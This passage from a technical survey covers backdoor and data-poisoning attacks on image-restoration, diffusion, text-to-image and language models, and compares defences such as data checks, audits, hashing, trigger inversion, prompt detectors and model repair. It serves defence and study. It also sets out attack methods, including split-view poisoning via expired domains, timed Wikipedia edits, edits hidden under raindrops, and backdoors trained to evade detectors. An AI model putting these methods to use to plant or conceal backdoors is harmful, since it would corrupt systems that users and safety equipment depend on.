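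They also suggest other random changes to the training images, such as flipping them or swapping their colour channels. These may block only some triggers. In Yang and colleagues' super-resolution tests, random colour changes probably blocked a colour-shift trigger but not a photo-filter trigger.

### Comparing each input with its target

Paired data allow a check that a classifier's dataset does not. The target should differ from the input only by the defect that the network is meant to remove. If $x$ is the input, $y$ the target and $D$ the process that creates the defect, the developer can calculate

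$$r = x - D(y)$$

and flag any pair in which $r$ is unexpectedly large. For super-resolution, $D$ shrinks the large image. The check should examine small regions separately, because an average over the whole picture would hide a changed traffic light, as PSNR does.

Published support for this check is indirect, and comes mainly from the criticism by Guo and colleagues that earlier super-resolution attacks used obviously mismatched pairs. There seems to be no published test of an automatic check on poisoned restoration data, so the predictions in this table are reasoning, not experimental results:

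| Poisoned example | What the comparison would show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Light that is red in the input and green in the target (Ding and colleagues) | A sharp colour change in one place | Caught |
| Negative pair with a red light in both pictures (Ding and colleagues) | Nothing unusual | Missed |
| Fixed photograph as the target (Yang and colleagues) | Two different scenes | Caught |
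| Slightly altered target and a faint trigger in the small image (Guo and colleagues) | A faint leftover pattern | Caught if the developer knows exactly how the small images were made |
| Rider who vanishes from the future frames (Shuai and colleagues) | An object that disappears | Uncertain, because objects also leave the view normally |

Missing the negative pairs would not matter much if the check caught all the positive ones, because negative pairs are harmless on their own.

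Super-resolution allows an even simpler defence, because the small training images usually come from shrinking the large ones. The developer can discard the supplied small images and make new ones from the large ones. This removes any trigger that the attacker put in the small images, and every input then matches its target, so even a planted photograph becomes an ordinary training example. Guo and colleagues' altered targets would remain in the dataset and might slightly affect all enlargements, but the attacker would have no trigger to control the effect.

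Real photographs of raindrops are harder to check because the developer cannot reproduce the exact drops. The check would have to judge whether each difference looks like the blur and distortion that a drop causes. An attacker could evade this check by placing the edit under a drop. If the drop makes a speed-limit sign unreadable in the input, the target can show a different number and the pair will still look normal.

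### Random audits

A developer can also have people inspect a random sample of the data. If $p$ is the poison rate and $q$ is the chance that an inspector recognises a poisoned example, the chance of finding at least one in $n$ inspections is

$$1-(1-pq)^n$$

The poison rate in the main attacks on the raindrop remover was 6.25%. If inspectors recognise every poisoned pair, they have a 96% chance of finding one by checking 50 pairs. If they recognise only one in ten, the chance drops to 27%, and they need to check about 480 pairs to raise it to 95%. At ten seconds per pair, that would take 80 minutes, which is little time for a developer of safety equipment to spend.

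The main uncertainty is how often inspectors would recognise a poisoned pair. Ding and colleagues tried to make this less likely by using a program that predicts which parts of a picture attract attention. They placed the traffic lights away from those parts, in pictures with plenty of other things to look at, but did not report a test with human inspectors. This version of the attack had a poison rate of 10%, so 50 inspections would have a 39% chance of catching at least one poisoned pair even if inspectors recognised only one in ten of them.

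An inspector who only compares inputs with targets will also miss the negative pairs, which make up half of the poison in the triggered attack. This lowers the detectable poison rate from 6.25% to about 3.1%, and the chance of finding poison in 50 inspections from 96% to 80%, even if the inspector recognises every positive pair.

Random audits are unlikely to find very sparse poison. If one example in a million is poisoned, checking 10,000 random examples has only about a 1% chance of finding a poisoned one, even if the inspector misses nothing. A 95% chance requires checking about three million examples, which is four years of full-time work at ten seconds each. Poison this sparse is a realistic concern, since 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model trained on 260 billion tokens.

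Sorting the data by caption before inspecting it can help. In the garbage-truck attack by Pan and colleagues, about half of the pictures with the target caption were false examples when the poison rate was 10%. Five randomly chosen pictures with that caption would have a 97% chance of including a false one. The developer doesn't know which caption is the target and would have to check them all, but checking five pictures for each of 10,000 captions takes only 50,000 inspections.

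### Links whose contents change

Many web-scale image datasets are lists of captions and links, because storing and sharing the pictures would be expensive or raise privacy and copyright problems. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that this lets an attacker replace pictures after the publisher has collected them. When a website's domain expires, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the later user see different data.

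On the day one collection of 747 million pictures was released, 0.1% of them were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000. Carlini and colleagues bought a few such domains for each dataset they studied and recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack.

This kind of attacker controls the pictures but not the captions, so they cannot add a secret word to a caption, but they can choose domains with useful captions. In a local copy of LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset. A model trained to match pictures with captions then misclassified a chosen picture in the intended way 60% of the time. Carlini and colleagues did not test an image generator.

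Carlini and colleagues also describe an attack on text datasets made from periodic copies of Wikipedia. The copying follows a predictable schedule, so an attacker can edit an article just before it is copied. Editors may soon undo the change, but it remains in the copy. Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way if Wikipedia did not block the account or limit its edits. Holding each copy for a day before release would give editors time to undo about 90% of the malicious edits, compared with 50% after five minutes.

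A dataset's publisher can guard against changed pictures by listing a cryptographic hash for each one, a short code computed from the file that changes if any part of the file does. Users then discard every download that does not match its hash. This prevents split-view poisoning but wastes a lot of data, because harmless changes such as resizing also alter the hash. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match one.

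Six of the datasets in the study added hashes after the warning, and a popular download program added an option to check them. LAION (2024), the organisation behind LAION-400M, announced an updated collection of 5.5 billion links in *Releasing Re-LAION-5B*. Users can check their downloads against hashes that LAION computed in early 2023. A matching hash shows only that a picture has not changed since then, so a picture that an attacker replaced earlier would pass.

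Developers still download datasets from lists of links. *Theia* (2026) describes a program that collected 100,000 pictures for a dataset distributed this way. The program rejects incomplete files and error pages served as pictures, but these checks would not catch a complete picture that an attacker had substituted.

A provenance record can also include where each example came from and when. Carlini and colleagues propose public logs of links, captions and hashes, so that all users can confirm they received the same dataset. Users could detect a publisher who sends different data to different people, but not an attacker who openly publishes a poisoned dataset, as Yang and colleagues assume, because that dataset would have correct hashes and a complete record.

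### Checking captions against pictures

A false caption may be detectable even if the file has not changed. A common filter uses CLIP to convert the picture and the caption into vectors and scores their similarity. A low score suggests that the caption describes something else. LAION includes this score with every pair in LAION-5B.

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested such a filter on 19 attacks. It removed 36.5% of the poisoned examples on average, but it removed all of them for one attack and none for two others. Many newer attacks use pictures and captions that plausibly belong together, so their scores look normal.

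Their own method, TraceGuard, compares each pair with the rest of the dataset. One of its measures finds the ten pictures most similar to picture $i$ and checks whether their captions also resemble caption $i$:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \cos(t_i, t_j)$$

$N(i)$ is the set of ten similar pictures, and $t_i$ and $t_j$ are the vectors for the captions. A low score means that similar pictures have different captions. Other measures make the reverse comparison and look for repeated phrases. TraceGuard then looks for examples that rank as suspicious on several measures. It removed 98.4% of the poison on average, along with 5.4% of the clean data.

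TraceGuard did much better than the simple filter, but it has serious limits. When Li and colleagues varied the poison rate, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four rates they tested between zero and 5%. It also removed 5% to 20% of datasets that contained no poison. In one attack, varying the wording of the poisoned text reduced the share of poison TraceGuard found from 100% to 12.67%. The experiments covered models that match pictures with text or answer questions about pictures, not text-to-image generators.

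Removing most of the poisoned examples does not always stop an attack. TraceGuard detected 91.3% of the poisoned examples in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack still succeeded 94.0% of the time after filtering. In a separate control experiment, removing only the detected examples left a success rate of 79%, while removing every poisoned example reduced it to 1.55%.

Another filter looks for outliers among the pairs, and its success can depend heavily on the test. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that removing the most suspicious 1% of a dataset stopped an attack that used a patch as its trigger, and that removing 5% was enough to stop attacks with other triggers. In Li and colleagues' comparison, what appears to be the same filter found only 4.8% of the poisoned pairs in a patch attack.

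Developers can also replace the original captions with machine-written ones. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13 text-to-image models in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*. They found that every model since DALL-E 3 with published information about its captions used machine captioning. Developers adopted it to improve the captions, but it also protects against simple poisoning. A captioning program would replace the false garbage-truck caption with a correct description of the stamped picture. A hidden trigger character in the original caption should disappear too. *Nightshade* can survive recaptioning because it alters the picture and keeps a correct caption.

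Wu and colleagues then attacked the captioning program itself. They made faint changes to pictures so that the program would describe, for example, a statue as a cat. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on each of three open captioning models, and also worked on commercial services from Google and Microsoft. Generators trained on the resulting pairs produced the wrong object for the affected prompts 94% to 99% of the time. Simple changes to the pictures before captioning disrupted most of these attacks, but the attacker could adapt to them. Cleaning the pictures with a diffusion model worked better but made the captions worse.

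Text-to-image models may also train on people's choices between two pictures, and poison in these data is hard to filter too. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tests an attack whose pictures fit the prompt but have hidden features of another concept. When annotators judged the poisoned pairs again without knowing the original labels, they chose the attacker's intended label 91.67% of the time, so checking the labels would leave most of the poison in place. A statistical filter on the pictures' features caught 6.4% of the poisoned pairs when set to flag 1% of clean ones. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs with 500 poisoned, it would catch 32 poisoned pairs and wrongly flag 95 clean ones.

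## Defences that test or repair a trained model

Someone who downloads a trained model usually has no training data to filter. They can still change the model's weights, alter its inputs or search for the trigger. Each method has requirements, such as access to the weights, clean examples or an idea of how the attack works.

### Pruning and fine-tuning

Fine-pruning is meant to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. The defender runs clean examples through the network, deletes the neurons that respond to them least, and then briefly trains the remaining network on clean examples. The method comes from work on classifiers, where a neuron that detects the attacker's stamp is mostly inactive when the stamp is absent. The defender needs the model's weights and a set of examples known to be clean. Ding and colleagues point out that such a set may be hard to obtain.

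They pruned up to about 30% of the neurons in their raindrop remover. The PSNR and SSIM of the restored images fell with more pruning, but the hidden task remained. The pruned network turned red lights black instead of green, which is still dangerous because a detector could take a black light for one that is switched off. The evidence is four example pictures, with no count of how many lights the pruned network still changed.

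Pruning probably works less well here because a restoration network uses most of its filters on every image. A filter that helps paint a green light may also help paint grass, so it stays active on clean images and the defender doesn't prune it. The black lights may mean that pruning disabled the filters that added green but not those that erased red.

Fine-tuning without pruning had even less effect on the denoisers that return a picture of a bug. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned five backdoored denoisers for up to 50 passes on clean images amounting to 10% of the original training set. At every check, the SSIM between the triggered outputs and the bug picture was at least 0.9978.

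The two-term loss for poisoned data explains why. Clean images contribute only to the first term, which the attacker's training has already made small, so they change the weights little. None of them trains the network on what to do when the trigger is present. The defender has to find the trigger before making examples that do, like the ones Zhai and colleagues used.

### Altering the input

A defender can instead try to damage the trigger before it reaches the network. This needs neither the weights nor clean data, so even the user of an online service can do it.

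Jiang and colleagues tested two such methods on their image-to-image networks. The first was bit-depth reduction, which rounds each pixel to one of a smaller number of brightness levels. The attack remained highly effective as they reduced the bit depth, probably because rounding makes the trigger pattern coarser but leaves most of it in place. Their trigger changes a pixel by up to 15 of the 255 levels. If the defender keeps only 16 levels, they are 17 apart, and a pixel that the trigger raises by 15 still moves up to the next level about 88% of the time.

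The second method, image compression, weakened the attack, but at every setting it did more harm to the restoration of ordinary images. Compression discards the fine detail that a denoiser or super-resolution network is supposed to recover. Guo and colleagues note that there is little research on defending super-resolution networks, and say that the same two methods can be adapted to them.

Jiang and colleagues also adapted STRIP, a method that detects triggered inputs to classifiers. The defender blends a suspicious image with many clean ones and runs each blend through the network. If the trigger survives blending, all the outputs should show the attacker's target and therefore look alike. They blended images with 400 clean ones, but the results for triggered and ordinary images were almost the same. They explain that blending destroyed the faint trigger, so it no longer activated the backdoor.

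A simpler check compares each output with its input, much as a developer could compare the two images in a training pair. A program would reject an output that shows a bug instead of the street scene. The check needs no access to the model, but it would probably miss the version of the attack that returns the correct photograph with a faint pattern added.

With a diffusion model, the defender can also intervene during generation. Chou and colleagues tested this on BadDiffusion by clipping (forcing every pixel back into the normal range) after each denoising step, and considered it a simple and potentially effective defence. It may work because adding a trigger to full-strength noise pushes many values out of this range, and clipping then removes part of the trigger. The defender has to control the sampler but does not need to know the trigger.

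### Inspecting a GAN's weights and outputs

Rawat and colleagues tested checks for a buyer who has a finished GAN and its weights but lacks the means to train one. The buyer may know what the attacker's target looks like, for example because certain images would be illegal, but does not know the trigger.

The simplest check is to inspect the model's structure and weights. If the model has two separate computing paths, one may exist only for triggered inputs. Large blocks of zeros in a weight matrix can reveal the same separation inside a layer. Unusually large bias values may come from a trigger with extreme values, such as the -100 that Salem and colleagues used. A network much larger than others built for the same job may need the extra capacity for a second task.

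The buyer can also run the model on ordinary noise and look for neurons that stay inactive. Another warning sign is that the model's outputs change a lot when the buyer slightly changes its weights or inputs.

Finally, the buyer can examine the outputs. Rawat and colleagues prove that ordinary noise must sometimes produce abnormal pictures if the trigger lies within the normal range of the noise and the target differs clearly from the normal data. A generator is a continuous function, so its output cannot jump from a digit to the attacker's picture, and some noise vectors must produce something in between.

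However, the chance of drawing a trigger at random can be extremely small. If the noise vector has 128 values and abnormal pictures appear only when all of them are positive, the chance is $2^{-128}$, or about 3 in $10^{39}$. Random sampling works much better when ordinary requests set off the hidden task, as with Pan and colleagues' garbage trucks, where the generator amplified the stamp.

Instead of sampling, the buyer can search for a noise vector $z$ that brings the output as close as possible to the target:

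$$\min_z \|G^*(z) - x_{\text{target}}\|^2$$

Here $G^*$ is the suspect generator and $x_{\text{target}}$ is the attacker's picture. The team compared this search with a million random samples. Each cell gives the squared distance between the target and the closest output, first for handwritten digits and then for CIFAR-10:

| Generator | Closest of a million random outputs | Closest output found by the search |
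|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,820; 1,078 | 821; 263 |
| Salem and colleagues' attack | 1,824; 337 | 0.08; 0.22 |
| Backdoored from scratch | 882; 857 | 0.10; 0.51 |
| Retrained to copy its earlier outputs | 1,814; 1,069 | 0.002; 0.002 |
| New units added and trained | 1,814; 1,078 | 816; 363 |

None of the random samples looked like the target, even where the distance was lower than for a clean model. The search found the target almost exactly in three of the four attacks but failed when the attacker had added new units. The team suspects that the separation between the old and new units leaves the search with almost no gradient to follow. They devised another search that worked, but it requires the defender to know which weights the attacker added.

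That separation also leaves blocks of zeros in the weight matrices, which the first check can find. In another attack, an attacker can join a clean generator to a second one and add a switch that selects the second when the trigger appears. Random sampling won't reveal this arrangement, but anyone who reads the model's structure can see it. Buyers therefore shouldn't rely on outputs alone, and Rawat and colleagues recommend combining the checks.

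Their results also show that the checks rely on judgement and prior knowledge. The search in the table needs a copy of the target, and without one the buyer can only look for outputs that differ from the rest. The team's attack on StyleGAN added 4.7 million parameters, an increase of about 18%, which they considered substantial but not enough to raise immediate suspicion.

### The shift that a trigger leaves

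Trigger inversion tries to recover an unknown trigger from the model itself. In a classifier, the defender can search, label by label, for a small pattern that makes the network assign that label to every image. In *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, Truong and Le explain that this does not carry over to diffusion models because there is no short list of possible outputs to test, and a gradient search would have to work back through up to thousands of denoising steps. Defenders instead look for traces of the trigger in the individual steps.

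BadDiffusion leaves such a trace because the model's predictions include a fraction of the trigger, about one half at the first step of generation. This removes the trigger step by step, a process Truong and Le call the "trigger shift".

Suppose the defender adds a candidate trigger $\tau$ to many random draws of noise, runs the first denoising step on each, and averages the predictions. The random parts cancel out. If $\tau$ is the real trigger, about half of it remains. In outline, the defender therefore looks for

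$$\hat r = \arg\min_\tau \Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\tau,\,T)\big] - \lambda\,\tau\,\Big\|^2$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction, $T$ is the noisiest step and $\lambda$ is the fraction, here about 0.5. The defender improves $\tau$ step by step by following the gradient, as in training, but leaves the model's weights unchanged.

A clean model should respond differently, because its normal input at the noisiest step is almost pure noise. An ideal clean model would therefore treat the whole candidate as noise. Where a pixel of the candidate has the value 1, the average prediction would be 1 in the clean model and 0.5 in the backdoored one.

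The search can fail by ending at a blank candidate, $\tau = 0$, which also satisfies the formula. The right value of $\lambda$ also depends on the attack. For the version of VillanDiffusion designed for faster samplers, $\lambda$ is about 1 at the noisiest step. An ideal clean model would give the same value, so in theory this step cannot separate the real trigger from any other pattern. The defender therefore benefits from knowing the type of attack and from looking at later steps.

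### Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion

Elijah was the first defence for diffusion models that both reconstructs a trigger and decides whether the model has a backdoor. It reconstructs the trigger using only the shift at the first denoising step. It then generates pictures with the recovered trigger and measures the variation within each picture and the distance between pictures. Low values of both suggest a backdoor, because a working trigger produces the same picture every time. This test suits a fixed target such as the hat, but it should be less reliable when the target is a varied class of images, as in some versions of TrojDiff.

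TERD first estimates a trigger by adding the same candidate to two different draws of noise and comparing the denoised results. It then generates pictures with this estimate and refines the trigger by treating them as examples of the attacker's target. A bad first estimate can therefore lead to a bad refinement. TERD examines the recovered trigger, rather than the pictures, to decide whether the model has a backdoor. An attacker can defeat this test with a trigger that resembles ordinary noise.

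According to Truong and Le, both programs do well when the attacker uses a high poison rate and a simple trigger, such as a white square. They often fail to recover the trigger when its shape is more complicated or the poison rate is low. Elijah also missed some of the backdoors that Aiken and colleagues designed to respond to ordinary noise.

PureDiffusion, Truong and Le's own method, searches for a pattern that explains the trigger shift at many steps instead of one. The hard part is working out how much of the trigger the model removes at each step, and they give three ways to do this, depending on how much of the model the defender can access. They derive the shift separately for BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion, so here too it helps to know the type of attack.

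A second loss steers the search towards patterns that, when added to two different draws of noise, make the model change both in similar ways during denoising. The real trigger should have this effect because it makes the model push both draws towards the same target picture. PureDiffusion then examines both the recovered trigger and the pictures it produces, whereas Elijah relies on the pictures and TERD on the trigger.

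Truong and Le report almost perfect detection with their own method, including of triggers that Elijah and TERD missed. However, they ran the comparison themselves and chose the difficult triggers. The result covers only the attacks they tested, and their *TooBad* showed that newer triggers can be much harder to find.

The same search can help an attacker. A recovered trigger sometimes activates the backdoor more reliably than the original, because the search has fitted it to the finished model. Truong and Le report that refining triggers this way raised the success rates of existing attacks to nearly 100% and cut training time by a factor of up to 20. A defender therefore doesn't need to recover the original trigger, since any pattern that reliably produces the target is evidence of a backdoor.

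All three programs look for a pattern in the starting noise. They are not designed to find a trigger word in a prompt or a backdoor in a text encoder, so a text-to-image model needs other tests.

### Detecting triggers in prompts

Detectors for text-to-image models usually examine one prompt at a time to check whether it has activated a backdoor. They do not need to reconstruct the trigger, but they can find a backdoor only if someone submits a prompt containing the trigger. An auditor who tests a backdoored model only with innocent prompts will therefore not find the backdoor, so these detectors are most useful for monitoring a service in operation.

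T2IShield examines the cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each word of the prompt affects each part of the picture. In "a dog on a beach", the maps for "dog" and "beach" normally highlight different areas. A trigger that changes the whole picture tends to make the maps of the other words resemble its own. T2IShield measures this loss of variety in two ways. It can then locate the suspected trigger word and edit the model to remove the word's effect.

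NaviT2I masks each word of the prompt in turn and measures how much neuron activity changes at the first denoising step. Masking a trigger word tends to cause an unusually large change. Longer prompts take more time because they have more words to mask. Both methods need access to the model's internals.

UFID needs only the images the model generates. It makes random changes to the input, typically generates four images per prompt, and checks whether they are suspiciously alike. This works against a backdoor that always returns the same picture, but not against one that adds a small patch to an otherwise varied scene.

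### Comparing successive noise predictions

*Backdoor Sentinel* presents TNC-Detect, a detector for an auditor who is not allowed to see the model's weights because they are a trade secret. Instead, the company that runs the model supplies 500 clean prompts and the noise predictions the model makes while generating each picture.

The method compares the predictions at neighbouring steps. With prompt $c$, the difference at step $t$ is

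$$d_t(c) = \mathrm{MSE}\big(\hat\epsilon_t(c),\, \hat\epsilon_{t-1}(c)\big)$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and $\hat\epsilon_t$ is the predicted noise. This difference normally follows a steady course. When a trigger diverts the picture towards the attacker's target, the prediction changes abruptly at certain steps. The detector flags a prompt if, at any of the steps it checks,

$$d_t(c) > \mu_t + k_t\,\sigma_t$$

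Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the difference for clean prompts. The multiplier $k_t$ is 2.5 at the steps where clean prompts vary most, usually early in generation, and rises to 6 where they vary least.

The multiplier matters because the detector has about 30 chances to raise a false alarm on each prompt. If the differences were independent and normally distributed, a fixed multiplier of 2.5 would wrongly flag about 17% of clean prompts. A fixed multiplier of 6 would flag almost none but would miss weaker disturbances in the early steps. In the paper's tests, the varying multiplier had higher average accuracy than any of the fixed ones.

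The team compared the detectors on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with five attacks. These included BadT2I with a single character and with a phrase as the trigger, and a backdoor planted with DreamBooth, a method of teaching a model a new subject from a few pictures. The table shows how often each detector correctly classified a prompt as clean or triggered:

| Attack | T2IShield (better version) | UFID | NaviT2I | TNC-Detect |
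|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, single character | 51.6% | 50.9% | 91.4% | 93.8% |
| BadT2I, phrase | 51.1% | 58.9% | 74.5% | 91.2% |
| EvilEdit | 51.0% | 54.2% | 63.4% | 74.4% |
| VillanDiffusion | 72.4% | 91.9% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| DreamBooth | 59.1% | 66.7% | 52.7% | 74.9% |

If half the test prompts contained a trigger, guessing would score 50%, so T2IShield was almost useless against the first three attacks. All the detectors did best on VillanDiffusion, which tends to replace the whole picture with an obvious and consistent target. BadT2I and EvilEdit typically change only part of the picture. The DreamBooth backdoor causes its clearest disturbance in the middle or later steps, after the steps that NaviT2I examines.

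TNC-Detect averaged 86.1% accuracy, compared with 75.2% for NaviT2I, but it would still raise many false alarms in a busy service. Suppose 10 prompts out of 10,000 contain a trigger and the detector is right 86.1% of the time on both triggered and clean prompts. It would find about nine of the triggered prompts and wrongly flag about 1,390 clean ones, and someone would still have to inspect the flagged pictures.

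TNC-Detect reportedly used about 8 denoising steps per prompt on average, compared with 7 for NaviT2I, 50 for T2IShield and 200 for UFID. But its rule allows it to clear a prompt only after checking about 30 steps, so the average presumably covers only the prompts it flagged early. TNC-Detect adds little extra work, because the model runs the steps it checks anyway.

TNC-Detect still outperformed NaviT2I on newer models, though its average accuracy across four of the attacks fell from 83.6% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 78.5% on SDXL, a larger version. Stable Diffusion 3 predicts a direction of movement rather than the noise, so the team compared successive noisy pictures instead. On the two BadT2I attacks, the only ones tested on this model, TNC-Detect averaged 81.1% and NaviT2I 51.2%.

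The auditor also has to know which guidance weight the company used for each picture. Detection became much worse when the team compared pictures made at one weight with clean measurements from another. Using separate clean measurements for each weight solved the problem. An attacker who knows about the detector can train the backdoored model to keep successive predictions similar. This made the backdoor harder to detect but noticeably reduced picture quality, with or without the trigger.

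Companies may also not want to share the noise predictions, because a competitor could use them to help copy the model. *Backdoor Sentinel* suggests analysing them inside protected hardware that releases only the result, but does not build or test such a system.

### Repairing a model from one flagged prompt

The paper's second method, TNC-Detox, repairs a model after the detector has flagged a triggered prompt. Repairing the model requires access to its weights, so the company that runs it has to do this. The company also needs a reference model that does not respond to the same trigger, but only has to generate pictures with it.

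A language model first writes 100 longer versions of the flagged prompt, keeping the original wording so that the unknown trigger stays in. For each version, the reference model makes a normal picture and the backdoored model makes a corrupted one. The company then fine-tunes the backdoored model with the loss

$$L = \|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon\|^2 + 0.1\,\cos\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c),\ \epsilon_\theta(x^{\text{bad}}_t, t, c)\big)$$

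where $x_t$ is the normal picture with noise $\epsilon$ added and $x^{\text{bad}}_t$ is the corrupted picture with noise added. The first term teaches the model to produce the normal picture even though the trigger is in the prompt. The second makes its predictions for the two pictures point in different directions, which disrupts the route to the attacker's target. This is the remedy that ordinary fine-tuning lacked, because the training examples now contain the trigger even though nobody has identified it.

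The training covers only the part of generation where the detector found the disturbance, the first 20% for BadT2I and the first 60% for EvilEdit and DreamBooth. It takes 50 steps, about three minutes on one graphics processor. With 50 steps spread over the whole of generation instead, the phrase version of BadT2I still succeeded 41.8% of the time. After 200 such steps its success rate fell to 0.3%, but ordinary pictures were worse than with the targeted repair.

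The team compared TNC-Detox with two methods that edit what a model associates with particular words, UCE and REFACT. These are the averages over four attacks:

| Model | Attack success rate | FID on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 84.9% | 42.89 |
| REFACT | 48.5% | 43.02 |
| UCE | 23.2% | 90.21 |
| TNC-Detox | 1.5% | 42.40 |

The paper describes the repair as disabling 98.5% of triggered samples, but the trigger had already failed in about 15% of them before the repair. The fall in the attack's success rate from 84.9% to 1.5% is a better measure, and it is still very large. The repair also held when a prompt contained up to five copies of the trigger. With five copies, only about 0.1% of the pictures showed the attacker's target.

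The average FID ended below its starting value only because of the DreamBooth case, where the FID fell from 54.80 to 35.11. Ordinary pictures became worse in the other three cases, most of all for EvilEdit, where the FID rose from 36.28 to 44.36.

A test on EvilEdit also shows why removing a trigger word can be a poor repair. The attack made the phrase "beautiful dog" produce a zebra. UCE gave the phrase the meaning of an empty prompt, which left the model without a description of what to draw. The attack's success rate fell from 46.8% to 0.6%, but the FID on ordinary prompts worsened from 36.28 to 112.40. TNC-Detox instead trains the model on pictures of dogs from the reference model.

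In the main tests, however, the reference model was a clean copy of Stable Diffusion v1.4, the model the attackers had altered. A company with a clean copy could use it instead of repairing the altered one. The repair makes more sense for a company that has since trained the altered model on its own data and wants to keep that work. The team also used version 1.4 as the reference for repairing SDXL, which is closer to that situation.

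### Reconstructing triggers in language models

A language model's trigger can be almost any string of text, so it is impossible to try every possibility. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), from a team at Microsoft, describes a scanner that narrows the search. Backdoored language models tend to memorise some of their poisoned examples, and can reproduce parts of them when prompted with the right opening text. The scanner collects this output, takes short fragments from it as candidate triggers, and tests whether each one causes the unusual attention patterns and outputs that the team found in backdoored models.

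The defender needs the model's files but not its training data, and need not know the trigger or the target. The scanner runs the model without retraining it. It works best when the trigger always produces nearly the same output. A backdoor that inserts different security flaws into different programs is harder to recognise because the scanner has no single response to look for.

### A limit from cryptography

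Some backdoors are provably impossible to detect under standard cryptographic assumptions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who pays someone else to train a classifier, and describes two ways that person could plant a backdoor. The first works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the attacker can produce but that the model can check. The attacker slightly alters an input so that it carries a signature, and the model changes its answer if the signature is valid. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody with realistic computing power who can only query the model can find an input on which it differs from the honest version. The second backdoor is undetectable even to someone who can read the weights and the training data, but the proof covers only certain simple classifiers built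 on random features. Here the attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. Both proofs assume that the attacker trains the model, so they do not apply to someone who can only alter its training data. They also do not directly cover image generators or language models.
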